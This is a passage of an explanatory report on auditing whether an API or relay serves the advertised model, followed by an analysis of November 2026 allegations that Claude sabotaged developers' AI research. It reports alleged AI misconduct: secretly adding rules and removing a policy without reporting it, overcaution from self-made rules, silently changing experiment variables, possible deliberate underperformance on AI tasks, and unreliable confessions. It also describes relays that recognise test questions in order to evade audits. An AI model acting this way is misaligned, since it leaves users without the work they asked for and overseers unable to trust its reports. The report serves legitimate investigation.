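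A difference still doesn't prove dishonesty. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that comparing an API with a single reference installation can make legitimate choices about how to run a model look like substitution. It proposes a test that needs only the text of the answers to look for a provider that sends some requests to a cheaper model and the rest to the advertised one. The test relies on answers that the advertised model would have been unusually unlikely to write, known as likelihood tails. The researchers required a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest provider in their evaluation. That is useful for screening, but someone who tested ten honest providers could expect up to one false alarm.

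Partial substitution is hard to catch when it is rare. If a provider altered 0.03% of requests at random, an auditor would need to send about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance that at least one was altered. A single altered answer would probably not stand out among the other 9,999.

Relays, which are services that pass requests on to another company's model, raise a further problem. A relay may recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore tests each question separately. For each one, it compares how often the relay and a trusted reference give each possible answer, and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing has changed. It then combines the p-values with a method called the Cauchy combination test. With m questions of equal weight, the calculation is

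T = (1/m) Σ_j tan[π(0.5 − p_j)]

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

Suppose 19 of 20 questions have a p-value of 0.5, which suggests no change, and the last has 0.0005. The 19 contribute nothing to T, and the combined p-value is 0.01. A simple average of the p-values would be about 0.48, so the one suspicious question would go unnoticed. But if the relay recognises every test question, this method won't detect a change.

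*Log-probability tracking* needs much less text. The investigator regularly sends the same short prompt, asks for one token and records the probabilities that the API returns. If the probability of a certain token has stayed very close to 90% for weeks and then falls to 86%, a few requests may be enough to notice. An investigator who could only count how often the token appeared would need about 1,000 answers from before the change and 1,000 from after it. The record has to be long enough to show how much the probabilities normally vary, since server load also changes them slightly.

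| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A general change in the model's answers | A change that affects only other subjects | Many answers from the API and a trusted copy |
| *API-TAIL* | A substitute model that answers some of the requests | Very rare substitution | Many answers, and calibration on honest providers |
| *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* | A change that shows up on only a few questions | Substitution when the relay recognises the questions | Repeated answers from the relay and a reference |
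| Log-probability tracking | Small changes in the probabilities over time | Changes that don't affect the chosen prompts | One token per request, if the API returns probabilities |

None of these tests shows whether the new answers are worse, or why they changed. They work best for open-weight models, because anyone can run a trusted copy. For a closed model, the only reference may be earlier answers from the company's service or another platform that runs the same model. If a hidden change affects only certain subjects, the test prompts have to include them.

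### The November 2026 allegations against Claude

In late November 2026, several developers accused Claude of deliberately damaging their AI projects. The answers and code were readable, so these complaints concern functional errors.

Pietro Schirano, an AI developer, wrote on November 24 that Claude would try to sabotage research "at every stage". His post drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Schirano had built a tool that sent research work to OpenAI's or Google's models instead. Three days later, a developer known as Astropulse compared an image model built by Claude and trained for 24,000 steps with one built by Google's Gemini Neon and trained for 4,000. Both were trained on the developer's own work. Astropulse also had Gemini Neon inspect other projects, and concluded that Claude had "spiked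 every codebase it touched". Removing Claude's changes reportedly made one program's model run 1.6 times faster.

A third complaint had little to do with AI research. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper, wanted to filter matches by race and estimated IQ. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reports his claim that Claude secretly added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and sabotaged the IQ model. In the record Kozloski posted, Claude apparently agreed to add a race policy, then removed it without reporting the removal.

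#### Anthropic's answer

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied to Schirano that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". In a longer post a few days later, Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. Arbus also suggested that some of the reports looked like what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), a German account of the dispute, adds that Arbus said overcaution isn't specific to machine learning and also occurs in Opus 5.5.

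*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement of November 9, says that the company held back some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. On tasks such as improving language model architectures or optimising kernels for AI chips, Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5. The announcement also says that this did not affect traditional machine learning research, and that Anthropic does not alter these abilities while the model is running. For a few subjects, the service visibly switches to Opus 5.

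The company's statements are less credible because Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard. That history makes suspicion reasonable, but it isn't evidence about Fable 5.2. Some of the screenshots that circulated in November came from the outdated Fable 5 system card.

#### Breunig's alternative explanation

Breunig (2026) offers a different account in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*. Companies train models to make decisions without constantly asking the user, and a decision the user disagrees with can look like sabotage if they discover it late.

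When Breunig used Claude for some unusual experiments, an offhand remark or a question meant for later would lead Claude to silently change many variables in the next run. Breunig then had to find the changes and repeat the work. Written instructions to change one variable at a time largely solved the problem. OpenAI's GPT models, the GLM models and models whose safety training people had removed had caused similar trouble. This is one person's experience, with no counts of how often it happened, but the comparison is useful because a secret Anthropic policy couldn't explain similar behaviour in other companies' models.

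Claude could still differ from the other models. Breunig notes that Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3 on benchmarks of AI development. Either the limits that Anthropic announced or a hidden change could account for that result, so the scores alone aren't evidence for one over the other.

#### What the evidence can support

Astropulse's image comparison used only one run of each model. The two agents may have chosen different designs or settings, and a poor early choice can spoil the training that follows, however long it runs. The speed measurement is more concrete, but it shows only that the code was inefficient. To learn whether Claude's code is unusually slow, Gemini Neon would have to inspect unlabelled code from several models and from people, without being told to look for sabotage.

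If the description is accurate, Kozloski's record is better evidence that an agent disobeyed an instruction and failed to report it. But a model might resist a request to filter people by race because of its ordinary training, so the record is weak evidence about whether Anthropic interferes with AI research.

The number of complaints is hard to interpret as well, because people post their worst experiences. If developers gave Claude a million long tasks and one in 10,000 went wrong in a way that looked deliberate, there would be 100 alarming stories without any sabotage. (These numbers are invented.)

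The competing explanations do predict different results, so the comparison procedure could separate them:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| A hidden change while the model is running, aimed at AI research | Fable 5.2 fails more often on AI tasks than on the same tasks in disguise |
| The limits that Anthropic announced | Fable 5.2 matches Opus 5.5 on kernels and model architectures but does better on other work |
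| Sabotage that Claude learned in training | Fable 5.2 does worse than Opus 5.5 on ordinary machine learning, even in short tasks |
| Overcaution | Failures increase with the length of the task on every subject, and fall when the user deletes the rules Claude wrote |
| Proactive decisions | Other companies' models make similar changes, and stricter instructions reduce them |

The test would be expensive. Suppose a reference model succeeds on 80% of both AI tasks and controls, while Claude succeeds on 60% of the AI tasks and 80% of the controls. Detecting that pattern with 80% power would take about 140 tasks in each of the four groups, or roughly 560 long agent runs. The investigator would also have to exclude any run in which Anthropic's visible safeguard blocked a request. KIberblick explains that the API marks a blocked request as a refusal in the category "frontier_llm", and that harmless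 machine learning work can trigger such a refusal.

No one had published such a test by the end of November. Breunig had seen screenshots and second-hand accounts but no full records or repeatable experiments, and KIberblick likewise found no independent, reproducible investigation. The missing material includes the original project files, the complete sessions, the exact model versions and settings, and the tasks on which Claude did well. Anthropic holds the rest of the evidence in its own records. Arbus asked users for their session IDs, which should let the company check what happened in those sessions, but outsiders would have to trust its account unless it let someone independent see the records.

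For now, the allegations show that some developers got poor or unrequested changes from Claude, but neither the allegations nor the denial establishes whether Anthropic arranged them.

### Why a model's confession is weak evidence

Schirano reported that Claude would admit to "a mistake" when challenged. This admission is weak evidence of a hidden change, because a model can't inspect its own weights or the software that runs it. A model is also very likely to apologize after a long conversation in which the user has become angry, whatever actually happened.

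Breunig suggests pretending to be angry after the model has done good work. It will usually give in and apologise. A confession to sabotage is weak evidence if the model confesses almost as often when it hasn't sabotaged anything. Suppose it would confess 95% of the time when it had sabotaged the work and 90% of the time when it hadn't. If an investigator initially put the probability of sabotage at 10%, a confession would raise it to only 10.5%. The investigator can measure the rate of false confessions by making the same accusation about work that has already passed independent tests.

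A model's denial is no better as evidence. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Breunig quotes, reports that Mythos 5.2 endorsed the document describing its intended values, but added in every response that this endorsement should not be trusted, because the model had been trained on the document. A model trained to deny sabotage might deny it sincerely, falsely or both, and a reader couldn't tell which from the wording.

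Asking the model for an explanation can still be useful when the answer involves something outside the model. If Claude replies that it skipped a step because of a line in a notes file, the investigator can delete the line and run the task again. Arbus's advice to have Claude list the rules it made for itself is useful for the same reason. The list may be incomplete or invented, but the investigator can remove each rule and check whether the failure rate changes. A change would be much better evidence than the model's explanation.
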